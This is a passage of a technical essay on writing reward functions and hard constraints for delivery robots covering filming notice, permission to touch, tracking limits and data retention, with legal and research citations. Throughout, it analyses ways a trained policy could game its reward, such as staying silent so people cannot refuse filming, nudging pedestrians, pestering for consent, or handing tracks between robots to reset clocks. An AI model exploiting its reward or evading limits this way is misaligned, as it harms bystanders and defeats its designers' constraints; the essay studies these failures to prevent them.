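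The refusal penalty gives the robot an incentive to leave people unaware of the filming, because they can refuse only if they know about it. Suppose the engineers decide that the light alone counts as notice to everyone nearby. The robot then loses 0.3 points by speaking and may prompt a refusal, which deducts another 0.5, while it loses nothing by staying silent. The policy learns not to speak, and only people who happen to see the light can use their right to refuse. This is a reason to set a strict standard for the "told" label, even though a stricter standard produces more penalties that the robot cannot avoid.

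### What to wire and what to train

Engineers should wire the indicator light to the camera's power supply rather than make it one of the policy's actions. The camera then cannot run with the light disconnected, and the policy has nothing to learn or exploit. Meta says its glasses go further, with a sensor that disables the camera if someone covers the light, according to ZDNet Korea's *[현장] 메타, 스마트 글래스 연내 한국 출시…몰래 촬영하면?* (2026). Meta's privacy manager argued that this would be much harder for users to get around than a software control.

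If a robot used that design and mud covered the light halfway across a road, the cameras would shut down and the robot could no longer see where it was going. Wiring the light to the storage and transmission circuits instead would let the robot keep steering by camera, but the light would be off while the cameras captured people for navigation. It would be safer to fit several lights, leave the cameras running while at least one is visible, and keep the range sensor working so that the robot can reach the kerb if every light fails.

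Barred places also need a switch rather than a penalty, since a robot that is running late might break the rule and incur the penalty. The robot can use a map to close its camera shutters and stop at the door of a sauna, where a member of staff collects the meal. The operator's name, the purpose of the filming and a QR code belong on a printed panel, which needs no software.

The robot still has to learn when to speak, how far away to be when it does, where to stop after a refusal and when to set off again. The right choice depends on the width of the pavement, the traffic noise and how many people are nearby, and an engineer would struggle to write a rule for every combination. For example, a robot that waits in the middle of a narrow pavement respects one person's refusal but blocks everyone else, so the policy might learn to pull into a gateway before closing its shutters.

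For that to work, the simulated pedestrians must sometimes overlook the light, hear the announcement, or object in words or gestures. If they never refuse, the refusal penalty never applies, and the policy learns nothing about giving way. The engineers cannot take the refusal rate from the field study of the robot that needed help, because its researchers counted offers of assistance rather than refusals. The engineers will have to guess the rate at first, vary it widely between episodes, and correct it once real people have refused the robot.

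## How can permission to touch people be encoded?

A delivery robot with a small arm could put a meal into the customer's hand instead of leaving it on the step. Its fingers would press against her palm, which she has agreed to. On the way, the robot may brush the shin of someone who steps back without looking, too lightly to hurt. It may also learn to nudge a man who is standing in its way, which is wrong even if it does so gently.

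A single penalty for contact handles all of these badly. If the engineers deduct 0.1 points for each newton of force on a person (a small apple weighs about one newton), handing over the meal with 5 newtons loses half a point, so the robot learns to drop the bag on the step. A 10-newton nudge loses 1 point but saves 20 seconds of waiting, worth 2 points, so the robot learns to nudge. If they triple the deduction, the robot just learns to nudge with 5 newtons. It also loses points for the brushed shin, even if the robot was standing still.

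### What the law and the safety standards measure

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, touching someone intentionally without consent is a civil wrong called battery, even if it causes no injury. The law excuses the ordinary contact of everyday life, such as jostling in public places. An English court accepted this in *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), but held that a policewoman had committed a battery when she took hold of a woman's arm to detain her without arresting her, regardless of how firm the grip was.

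Battery requires intent, and it is unclear whose intent a court would examine if a trained policy caused a robot to nudge someone. Accidental contact is usually a question of negligence instead, which depends on whether the operator took reasonable care.

Safety standards limit the force of contact but don't address whether a robot has permission to touch someone. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and the third edition of its first part came out in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). The force and pressure limits for each region of the body used to be in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2 now includes that specification's content, and The Robot Report says Part 1 has taken over requirements for robots intended to work alongside people. ANSI still sells the old specification with both new parts in its *ISO/TS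 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2* package.

The 2016 tables allow a robot that traps part of the body to press with up to 65 newtons on the face, 130 on the lower leg and 140 on the hand. The limits for the leg and hand double for a brief knock from which the person can recoil. The separate pressure limits matter because a screw head does more damage than a flat bumper pressing with the same force.

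None of these limits binds a robot on the pavement. ISO (2016) excluded non-industrial robots from its specification, though it said the principles could be useful elsewhere. iTeh's newer *Test methods for measuring forces and pressures in human-robot contacts* covers professional use in service settings, which may include a delivery business. The limits began as a workplace project by the German accident insurers' research institute, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, so an operator has no reason to assume that they protect a toddler.

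### China's plan for active confirmation

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan for a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report by 周 and 张 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, lists among the intended requirements that users would have to actively confirm intimate physical interaction. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) says that users would have to confirm explicitly and in advance, which goes a little further than Xinhua's Chinese wording.

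The ministry has not published a draft of the standard. From 3 to 9 December, it invited comments on its plan to write this and eight other standards for humanoids. It has allowed 18 months for each, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), so a text may not appear before the middle of 2028. The news reports do not define "intimate", and a wheeled box with an arm is probably not a humanoid.

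The idea of active confirmation is still useful to an engineer. It reverses the default of the Korean filming rule by treating silence as refusal.

### Permission as part of the robot's state

Engineers can store each permission as a record that the policy can read but not change. The record lists who gave the permission, the parts of the body it covers, its purpose, the greatest force allowed, when it expires, and whether the person has withdrawn it. When the robot meets someone new, no record exists, so it does not have permission to touch them.

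The cost of contact in each second is then

c = caused × [u × (1 − permitted) + max(0, F − F_max)]

Here "caused" is 1 if the robot brought about the contact and 0 otherwise, and "permitted" is 1 if a current record covers the contact. F is the greatest force during that second, and F_max is the lower of the safety limit for that part of the body and the limit the person agreed to. The penalty for touching without permission, u, is 20 points if the robot could have foreseen the contact, for example because the man had been in view for a second and the robot kept driving. Otherwise u is 1 point, which is enough to make the robot leave a margin around people. A nudge now loses the robot at least 20 points to save 2, however gentle it is.

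At the customer's door, the calculation might run like this, leaving out the usual deduction for time:

| Second | What happens | Permission | Force | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She presses "hand it to me" on the robot's screen | Begins: hands only, 30 seconds, up to 15 N | 0 N | 0 |
| 2 | The arm puts the bag into her palm | In force | 6 N | 0 |
| 3 | The bag slips and a finger brushes her wrist | In force, but not for the wrist | 3 N | 1 |
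| 4 | She says "stop" and the arm draws back | Withdrawn | 2 N | 0 |
| 5 | The arm reaches forward again to finish | Withdrawn | 4 N | 20 |

In second 4 the robot is still touching her after she has withdrawn permission. The arm takes time to move away, and letting go at once could make someone leaning on it fall. The engineers therefore count contact during an immediate retreat as permitted, and penalize any contact after permission is withdrawn if the arm isn't retreating.

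If permission to touch a customer leads to a completed delivery and asking carries no penalty, the robot's best policy may be to keep asking until the customer gives in. Deducting a small amount of reward for each request and blocking repeat requests after a refusal would prevent this. The confirmation should also come from the person at the door, since the customer who ticked a box in the app may have sent a child to collect the meal.

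Some researchers already train humanoids with parts of such a record. The reward in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) favours forces inside a comfortable band and penalises force at parts of the robot that should not be touching anyone, which resembles a limit on scope. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) sets a new force cap between 5 and 15 newtons every five seconds during training and gives it to the policy as an input, so that one policy learns to work under any cap in the range. Engineers could vary permission in the same way, granting, narrowing and withdrawing it in the middle of a handover.

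### Who caused the contact?

If the penalty left out the "caused" label, the robot would lose points whenever a pedestrian walked into it. Suppose this happens on one trip in ten and the robot loses 20 points each time. It then loses an average of 2 points a trip, so it will take a detour of up to 20 seconds to avoid a busy street. It learns nothing about touching people, because its own conduct made no difference to whether the pedestrian walked into it.

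Deciding whether the robot caused a contact raises the same problem as obstruction of a kerb ramp. Ashton's answer is a causal model, which is easier to supply in a simulator than in the street. The simulator saves its state every second. After a contact, it goes back three seconds and replays the scene with the robot braking at once. If the pedestrian still walks into the robot, "caused" is 0.

A robot can swerve in front of a jogger and still pass this test if it stops four seconds before she reaches it, because the replay starts after the swerve, when the robot is already stationary. A longer replay would catch the swerve, but only if the engineers compare the robot's behaviour with something better than braking, such as keeping to its side of the pavement at a steady speed. Choosing that comparison means deciding what reasonable care requires, so a lawyer should review it.

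The simulated jogger also needs to react to what the robot does in the replay. If she repeats her recorded path, she may run into a robot that a real jogger would have avoided, and the test will wrongly clear the robot. Even if she reacts, the result's accuracy depends on how well the simulator models the way people dodge.

### A light average with one hard blow

A sensor that takes twenty readings during a contact might record 10 newtons each time, or nothing nineteen times and 200 newtons once. Both contacts average 10 newtons. A limit of 50 on the average passes both, while a limit of 50 on the peak rejects the blow:

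average rule: (1/T) Σₜ Fₜ ≤ 50

peak rule: maxₜ Fₜ ≤ 50

Injury depends heavily on peak force, so average force is the wrong measure. A training budget for force is looser still, because it also averages over trips. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) instead expresses contact safety as a maximum force that depends on the context.

To train on the peak force, engineers can add the highest force so far in each contact to the robot's state and penalize only increases in that figure above the limit. With a limit of 50 newtons, successive readings of 40, 200 and 120 newtons then incur penalties for 0, 150 and 0 newtons. The record must reset when the contact ends, or a robot that had hit one person with 200 newtons could hit the next with 190 without penalty.

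Averages can also mislead in practice. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick small objects out of a person's open palm, with a 50-newton limit on the force on the hand. It compared its method with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep expected cost within a set limit at every update, and with SAC-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty during training.

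| Method | Picked up the object | Average force | Violations in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.2% | 9.9 N | 1 |
| CPO | 33.3% | 6.1 N | 7 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 14.8 N | 1 |

CPO had the lowest average force and the most violations. It completed the task in only a third of episodes, so attempts that never touched the hand may have lowered its average force. The paper gives ContactRL's violation rate as 0.2 per cent, but one violation in 1,000 is 0.1 per cent.

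### What a force reward really charges

ContactRL's force reward has one formula for contact below the limit and another for contact above it, but both simplify to 50 − F, multiplied by a weight of 2 in the final version. The only change at 50 newtons is therefore that the reward goes from positive to negative. The robot also earns 500 points for reaching the object, so a 200-newton grab nets 500 − 300 = 200 points. A gentle grab earns more, so the reward discourages excessive force but does not prohibit it.

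Still, the force term had a large effect. When the arm was rewarded only for reaching, it exceeded the limit in 52 per cent of simulated episodes. Adding the force term reduced this to 13 per cent. Doubling its weight and adding terms for smooth movement and a slower final approach cut this to the reported 0.2 per cent.

A delivery robot should not use this reward. The force term gives nearly 100 points for the lightest possible touch, as much as a delivery. That makes sense when the task requires touching a hand, but on the pavement it would train the robot to go round touching people unnecessarily. Under the permission formula above, gentle contact earns nothing by itself.

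When Mulkana and colleagues moved to a real arm, they supplemented the reward with a shield that limits the arm's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules, or about 0.8 metres per second for a moving mass of 0.93 kilograms. Twelve participants then held out five kinds of object in two positions, three times each. The force stayed below 10 newtons in all 360 trials. However, the participants had instructions to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot finish.

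The same energy limit would hold a 30-kilogram delivery robot to 0.14 metres per second near people, about a tenth of San Francisco's speed cap. That is probably too slow for the whole vehicle, but the limit could still apply to its arm. A kinetic energy limit also doesn't protect someone whose hand is trapped, because an arm pressing slowly against a wall can crush fingers with almost no kinetic energy. Preventing that requires a direct limit on the force of the robot's motors.

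### Ending the episode after a violation

Another way to enforce a peak limit is to end the training episode as soon as the robot breaks it, so that the robot loses any further reward. The simplest version can prevent learning. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints, including limits on joint torque (turning force) and on how hard its feet hit the ground. When every violation ended the episode, the robot earned no reward. They suggest that this happened because an untrained robot always breaks some constraint, so it never received useful feedback.

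Their method, constraints as terminations, ends the future reward with a probability δ that grows with the size of the violation. In practice, training multiplies the present and all later rewards by 1 − δ, and the robot carries on moving and can learn to recover. For each constraint,

δ = p × min(1, violation / largest recent violation)

and the constraint with the highest δ applies. For rules that the robot must never break, such as the limit on foot force, p is 1. For the others it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which lets the robot explore first and tightens the rules later.

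On flat ground in simulation, the trained robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for a rival constrained method, and earned more reward. The real robot made 160 attempts at stairs, a slope and a high platform. It succeeded in 79 per cent of them and again exceeded the limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A version that treated the task itself as a constraint succeeded in 91 per cent but exceeded the limit 1.7 per cent of the time. These trials involved no contact with people, so they show that the method can control torque peaks in a moving robot, but not how it would perform when the robot touches a human hand.

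The method assumes that rewards are never negative, but some of the delivery robot's rewards are. On the way home it can earn no more points and loses 0.1 every second, so with 300 seconds left its future rewards total −30. A collision with δ at 0.25 changes that total to −22.5, so the robot gains 7.5 points by hitting someone. Adding 0.1 points to every second would remove the negative rewards, but it would also remove the incentive to hurry. The engineers would do better to keep the fixed penalty for contact and add terminations only on the outward trip, when the robot still has a delivery reward to lose.

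Stopping episodes also has a drawback when training on real machines. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a paper on industrial assembly, points out that when force spikes abort episodes early, they waste data and skew what remains. To address this, it limits commanded force loosely in free space and more tightly when the robot detects contact.

### People who move

Limiting force is hard when a robot dresses someone, because it must pull cloth along an arm it cannot fully see. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) requires the force to stay under a threshold at every step. A policy trained in simulation proposes movements, and a second model predicts the force each would produce. The robot takes the movement the policy rates highest among those predicted to stay within the threshold. If there are none, it takes the one with the lowest predicted force.

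They tested this by moving from one simulator to another with different physics. Without the filter, the policy covered 77 per cent of the arm, with an average force violation of 45 simulator units. With the filter, it covered 74 per cent and the violation fell to 2.7. SAC-Lagrangian, trained on both vision and force, covered 52 per cent with a violation of 4.8. It needed 8,278 practice runs in the second simulator, compared with 225 for the filter. They also ran 240 trials with 10 people, who kept their arms still.

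The filter helps much less when the arm moves. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, tested it on simulated arms that reached, scratched or dropped during dressing. With the filter, the policy covered 37 per cent of the upper arm, compared with 36 per cent without it. The researchers explain that the next force is hard to predict when the arm's future position is unknown. They instead gave the policy force readings as an input and retrained it on 192 real dressing trials, with a penalty for excessive force. In simulation, the same approach covered 64 per cent.

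Twelve new participants then tried the system in 264 trials, 168 of which used the retrained policy. It covered 85 per cent of the arm on average, and participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate. A trial stopped if the force exceeded 18 newtons or if the participant asked. The researchers kept this peak limit and right of withdrawal outside the learned policy, which was sensible because the policy took about a second for each step.

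The reliability of the 18-newton stop depends on its sensor. Hao and colleagues estimated force from the torque at the robot's joints and smoothed the noisy readings before the policy received them. Smoothing hides short spikes, so a stop switch on the delivery robot should read the raw signal many times a second.

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimalist Compliance Control*, go further and control force without learning. ("Compliance" in their title means mechanical give.) They warn that learned force controllers lack guarantees and can produce large, unexpected spikes. Their controller estimates outside forces from motor current or voltage and makes the arm yield like a damped spring, whatever policy runs above it. In a test on a humanoid, it tracked positions more accurately than two learned controllers, but one of those seems to have pressed more lightly, judging by how far the humanoid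 tilted, which the researchers used as a stand-in for force. A company could run such a controller under the delivery robot's policy without buying a force sensor, but the company would have to measure peak forces itself before letting the arm near a customer's hand.

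## How can limits on tracking people be encoded?

To avoid a pedestrian, a robot has to follow her position for a few seconds. One camera frame shows where she is but not where she is going, so the software has to link images of her from consecutive frames to work out her speed. If this linking goes on for long enough, it becomes surveillance. A robot penalised for all tracking will bump into people, but with no penalty it will track anyone if doing so helps it brake less.

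Position tracking, which is all a robot needs to avoid collisions, links detections of a person from frame to frame while she stays in view. The tracker gives her a temporary number and records, say, that person 17 is four metres ahead and walking at 1.2 metres per second. Re-identification links her across a gap in time or between cameras, for example by matching person 17 to someone recorded ten minutes earlier. It usually compares appearance vectors, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a person's image. Biometric identification compares her face, gait or another bodily trait with a database to find out who she is.

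### What the law restricts

The EU AI Act's ban on real-time remote biometric identification is the best-known restriction, but it probably does not bind a delivery company. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, the ban applies only when someone uses a remote biometric identification system in real time, in a publicly accessible place, for law enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* adds that the ban applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. A delivery company that scanned faces to greet its customers would be outside the ban because its purpose is not law enforcement. If it scanned them for the police, it could be inside, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes work done on the authorities' behalf. Even the police may use such systems only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person, and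 only under a national law that permits it.

Other parts of the Act do apply to companies. Remote biometric identification is a high-risk use whoever does it, though the resulting duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines such a system as one that identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The Commission's *Biometrics*, a list of examples, excludes software that tracks a suspect across cameras by clothing colour and body outline, as well as software that only detects that people are present.

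Engineers may find it hard to stay within that limit. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines count gait as biometric data. A re-identification network learns its features during training, so its designers may not know whether it relies on a person's red coat or their gait.

The Act also bans building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping from the internet or CCTV, whether or not the purpose is law enforcement. The Bundesnetzagentur interprets the ban as covering temporary and decentralised databases. A fleet that stored a face vector for everyone it passed would come close to breaking the ban, although it is unclear whether a robot's own camera counts as CCTV.

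Predicting where a pedestrian will step may count as profiling under the GDPR, which defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their behaviour, location or movements. Profiling is lawful if the company has a legal basis for it, and people can object to some kinds. Stricter limits apply to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but braking for someone has no such effect. The GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data to identify a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

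Laws on following people tend to depend on purpose. In England, following someone can amount to stalking, but the offence requires a course of conduct on at least two occasions, by a person who knows or ought to know that it amounts to harassment. Florida restricts using a drone to record people on private property with intent to conduct surveillance, which does not cover a wheeled robot on a pavement. Neither law sets how many seconds a robot may track someone, so the company has to choose a limit.

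### When a track becomes personal data

A track with a number instead of a name may well fall under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) supports this reading in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), on which it invited comments until 30 October, according to Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?*. In the Board's view, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently, and this does not require a name. The Board gives the example of live CCTV of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, so the description "black suit, with dog" identifies that person.

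On this reading, the robot identifies person 17 when it slows down for her but not for the man beside her. A lawyer could reply that braking for a moment is too trivial to count as different treatment, and the EDPB does not discuss robots. digidata also points out in *Anonymisation After SRB* that a unique record is not automatically personal data, since the test is what its uniqueness lets someone do. But the company should assume that its tracks are personal data from the first second. It cannot rely on having no interest in who the woman is, because the EDPB warns against treating lack of motivation as a safeguard.

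Long tracks are a much clearer case. The Board describes 24-hour location tracks from a phone app that still reveal where a user lives and works after names are removed. A delivery robot sees each person only briefly, but one that works the same street every morning could build a similar record if re-identification linked its sightings of the same person. If the company relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, deleting or anonymising data at once counts in its favour.

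### A clock on following

Suppose a woman comes out of a side street four metres in front of the delivery robot and walks in the same direction for 40 seconds. Both move at 1.2 metres per second, and the cameras see only her back.

The simplest encoding gives each tracked person a clock, τ, which counts the seconds they have spent within ten metres of the robot. Beyond a limit, here 20 seconds, the robot loses points for each person in each second:

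c = 0.5 if τ > 20, and 0 otherwise

Staying behind her for the full 40 seconds loses 10 points, a quarter of what a ten-minute trip earns. The robot scores higher by stopping for about five seconds, which loses 0.5 points and lets her get more than ten metres ahead. This is polite on a quiet pavement, but in a crowd all walking the same way, the robot drops back from one group into the next and loses time at every stop.

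The clock also counts sharing a route with someone as following them. To tell the two apart, the engineers can replay the scene in the simulator without the woman. If the robot takes the same route and points its cameras the same way, it was not following her, and the penalty doesn't apply. If it turns down a different street, it took the original route because of her. A policy could learn to follow people, for example because a brisk walker clears a path through a crowd.

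Under the replay test, the robot loses no reward for the 40 seconds. That seems legally right, since the robot neither chose her nor changed its route, but it may not seem right to her, particularly at night. Participants in the Brussels workshops described in *Responsible Service Robots* (van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues, 2025) raised concerns about surveillance and "being watched". A company could keep a small penalty for long coincidences, enough to make the robot hang back, without claiming that the law requires it.

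### A cost on learning who someone is

Time is a poor measure of what the robot has learned about a person. Information theory offers a better one. Let pₜ(u) be the probability, given everything the robot has recorded by second t, that the woman is person u. The remaining uncertainty, measured in bits, is the entropy

Hₜ = −Σᵤ pₜ(u) log₂ pₜ(u)

and the robot loses κ(Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ) points in each second, where κ is the price of one bit. Over the whole encounter the loss is κ times the total fall in uncertainty.

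If the Board's street has 64 people in it, eight might wear black suits and eight might have dogs, with only one person having both. When the robot doesn't know which person it is looking at, the entropy is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. Seeing the suit leaves eight candidates, or 3 bits, and seeing the dog as well leaves one candidate, or 0 bits. At a penalty of one point for each bit of uncertainty removed, the robot loses 6 points.

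The woman's coat and height might narrow 64 regular users of the pavement to 16, which gives the robot 2 bits of information about her identity in the first few seconds. The rest of the walk reveals nothing more unless she turns round or unlocks her front door in the robot's view, which could reveal the other 4 bits in a second. The policy can reduce the amount of identifying information the robot collects by keeping it at a distance or by relying on a range sensor instead of a camera.

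To calculate pₜ, the engineers need a stand-in for the snooper, such as a re-identification network that receives the robot's recordings in the simulator and guesses who each person is. A better network might learn more from the same recordings, so the measured figure is a minimum. The engineers also have to choose the list of candidates. Identifying one person among 64 takes 6 bits of information, but identifying one in a city of half a million takes about 19.

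Researchers have trained policies with related penalties, though mostly to solve a different problem. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) penalises the mutual information between an agent's action and a protected fact, which is how much seeing the action reduces uncertainty about the fact, on average. *adaPARL* (2023) lowers the reward when the mutual information exceeds a bound, to protect a user's private state from an eavesdropper in the cloud. Both limit what an onlooker learns from the agent's behaviour. A delivery robot needs limits on what its own sensors record, so its engineers would have to replace the actions in these formulas with recordings. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in human-robot interaction, comes closer because its learned privacy penalty also covers the agent's internal inferences. But the agent learns that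 penalty from its user's feedback, so it can't learn it from passers-by, who don't give feedback.

*PEARL* (2024) acknowledges that mutual information is an average. As with contact force, an average can hide one bad case, so the limit should apply to each person separately.

### A tracker that forgets

The engineers can also cap the tracker's memory with a hard constraint instead of a reward term. If the cap is ten seconds, the tracker gives everyone in view a new random number at least every ten seconds. It keeps their current position and speed but deletes the old number, path and appearance vector. The woman gets four numbers in 40 seconds, and the robot never holds more than ten seconds of her walk.

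A policy with its own memory can retain information about a person after the tracker is cleared. Many policies carry a summary of the past from one step to the next, and they can learn to store any useful detail in it, such as a person's red coat. The engineers must clear that summary as well, or use a policy whose only input is the last ten seconds of observations.

It can be dangerous for a robot to forget someone who is still nearby. If a child walked behind a parked van 12 seconds ago, the robot must still allow for someone coming out. It can mark a possible person behind the van on its map without keeping the child's appearance or path. A cap on tracking also interferes with the filming notice, because a robot that forgets whom it has told will repeat the notice to the same person. The robot can avoid this by copying one yes-or-no label, "told", from the person's old tracking number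 to their new one, which reveals almost nothing about them.

The table compares the encodings, at one point per bit and with the clock used without its replay test.

| What happens | Following clock | Information cost | Ten-second memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is behind her for 40 seconds by chance | 10 points | 2 points | No points; the robot forgets her path |
| It changes route to stay behind her for 40 seconds | 10 points | 2 points | No points; the robot forgets her path |
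| It sees her face for one second and matches it to a customer list | 0 | 6 points | No points; the match can still happen |
| It sees her for five seconds as she unlocks the home where she lives alone | 0 | 6 points | No points; the robot forgets the address |

No single encoding is enough. Only the clock combined with the replay test distinguishes the first two rows. Only the information cost registers the face match, and a company that wants to prevent it should leave face-matching software off the robot. The cap is the easiest to audit because an inspector can check what the tracker stores, but it allows the robot to follow someone down three streets as long as it keeps deleting its data about them.

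The clock also conflicts with the cap, because a tracker that keeps only ten seconds of data cannot run a 20-second clock. The simulator can run it, since it has the true identity of every simulated pedestrian. Developers can therefore use the clock to score the policy in training and leave it off the real robot. The policy then has to learn a behavior that works with its short memory, such as dropping back from anyone the robot has been behind for most of the last ten seconds.

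*BR-MoE* (2026), a proposal for analysing traffic video, similarly uses a hard filter to enforce its privacy guarantee and a reward only to encourage the system to use its privacy budget sparingly. This budget caps how much the system's outputs may reveal, and the reward falls as the system uses it up. The system trains on public or synthetic scenes, and its policy stays fixed once deployed, because further learning from private rewards would need its own privacy accounting.

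### Handing a person to the next robot

Suppose the delivery company has a robot every few streets. The first follows the woman for 20 seconds, then sends her position, speed and appearance vector to a second, which opens a new record with its clock at zero. Six robots can follow her for two minutes this way without a penalty. If the shared record helps each robot brake less, training the fleet together will favour the handover. The memory cap has the same gap, because the second robot's copy is new. A single robot can also restart its clock by briefly turning its camera away, if the tracker records her as a new person when she comes back into view.

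If the starting time is attached to the record, the second robot's clock will continue from 20, but this fails if the first robot sends only "red coat, heading north" and the second opens a new record from that description. A central server that added up each person's time across the fleet would catch this, but it would have to recognise everyone on every street, which is the surveillance the limit is meant to prevent.

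Engineers should penalize the fleet's combined tracking time in the simulator, where it can be added up without watching any real person. On the street, they should block messages about individual people and allow only summaries, such as the number of pedestrians on the next block. Summaries can still reveal individuals. If the count drops from six to five as a woman in a red coat turns the corner, the change is a record of her. To check for such inferences, the EDPB suggests producing the data again without one person's records and seeing whether the same inference about that person still works. If it does, the inference did not come from their data.

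Moving a track between robots does not make it anonymous. The company still controls the data, and a contractor that processes it on the company's instructions must treat it as personal whenever the company would have to. If the company is reasonably likely to share its tracks with an outside recipient, such as a city that also runs street cameras, and nobody can rule out that the recipient could identify people from them, the Board would count the tracks as personal data for the company as well.

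### What experiments have measured

Few experiments seem to train a robot to navigate with a penalty for tracking or identifying people. The robot studies cited here mostly test filters and planners, so they do not measure how many deliveries a robot would miss if its reward included a timer on how long it follows someone or a penalty for gathering information about people.

*Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) filters a robot's video against a formal privacy specification. In demonstrations with an indoor robot, a ground robot and a drone, the privacy measure stayed above the user's threshold of 0.80, and the filter's average success ratio was 0.97 across videos of various lengths. The filter changes the robot's images but does not train the robot to drive or look elsewhere.

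Less revealing sensors may be enough for some tasks. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB* (2026) built an indoor map from sharp depth readings and very coarse colour images, and used it to find chairs, sofas, tables and doors. It located both tables, but noise also produced two false ones. Because furniture doesn't move, the result does not show whether such sensors provide enough data to predict a jogger's path. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026) found in a user study that the colour resolution people wanted varied with the robot's distance from sensitive objects, and proposed a rule that sets the camera's resolution to match. *Position* (2026), on privacy in embodied AI, warned that too much masking can hide the cues a robot needs to find its target.

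Planners can penalise routes on which a robot would observe people. In simulations of a Fetch robot, *Robots as AI Double Agents* (2023) models the camera's view as a cone 42 degrees wide and two metres long, and accounts for where it overlaps the places people are likely to occupy. *PANav* (2024) plans privacy-aware paths with a vision-language model and includes a test on a real robot in an office. For drones, *Advanced Algorithms for Autonomous Guidance of Solar-powered UAVs* (2024) makes only the most sensitive areas no-fly zones and measures the risk in the others, because banning every sensitive area may leave no path. A delivery robot that had to avoid every identifiable pedestrian would have the same problem on most pavements.

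To test the encodings directly, researchers would train one policy with each encoding and one with none, then run the same re-identification network on each policy's recordings. Random guessing among 64 candidates would pick the right person 1.6 per cent of the time. The researchers would report how far the network exceeded that rate for each policy, along with the policy's delivery times and near-collisions. They would also need to repeat the test with several robots sharing a street.

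## How can data-retention rules be encoded?

Retention rules limit how long a robot can keep video of people on its disk. The video may still be there even if the robot's tracker deletes its records of people after ten seconds. Retention rules are harder to train on than rules about filming or touching, because the breach usually happens days after the recording, long after the trip has ended.

### Delete soon, but keep the evidence

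The GDPR's storage-limitation principle, which the Carter Center quotes in full, lets a company keep data that identifies people for "no longer than is necessary" for its purpose. The GDPR sets no specific retention periods, according to *How long should personal data be held*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

Regulators have suggested retention periods for ordinary video surveillance. EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026) says that a business can generally detect damage within one or two days, so storing footage for a few days is often enough, and it recommends automatic erasure. A company that wants to keep footage longer than 72 hours needs a stronger justification. In a guide for French local authorities, CNIL (2024) says that a few days usually suffice for cameras on public roads and that the maximum is, in principle, a month. Neither text covers delivery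 robots, but 72 hours is a defensible limit for their street video.

Other laws require companies to keep records. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Under its Annex III, published on EUR-Lex, machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must record data on their software's safety decisions, and this data must remain available for a year. A log of safety-software versions and interventions must remain available for five years. Both records are only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine conforms to the rules. It is debatable whether a robot counts as self-evolving if its policy stays fixed after training. The San Mateo ordinance has its own record-keeping duties.

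The EU AI Act also has logging rules, but they now apply less directly to robots. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep those logs for at least six months, as IAPP reports. The EU's 2026 Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The list includes Article 12 but not Article 26, so the six-month minimum may never bind a robot's operator. The Omnibus text on EUR-Lex leaves the GDPR unaffected.

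One recording can fall under both kinds of rule. Suppose the delivery robot brakes hard for a jogger. The video shows her face, so storage limitation applies. But the braking software also used the video, so the video is arguably data about a safety decision, which the company must keep for a year.

The company can often avoid the conflict by keeping a braking log of distances, speeds and commands for a year and deleting the images after 72 hours. But a log built from the person detector's output cannot show someone the detector missed, so an investigator might need the images. If the safety rule requires images, the company has a lawful purpose for keeping a copy, but the word "exclusively" bars it from using that copy to train its next robot.

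### Why a penalty at the deadline fails

Suppose the engineers deduct 100 points if a clip still exists 72 hours after the robot saved it. At one step a second, the deadline is 259,200 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty's weight at the moment of saving is

0.99²⁵⁹²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹¹³¹

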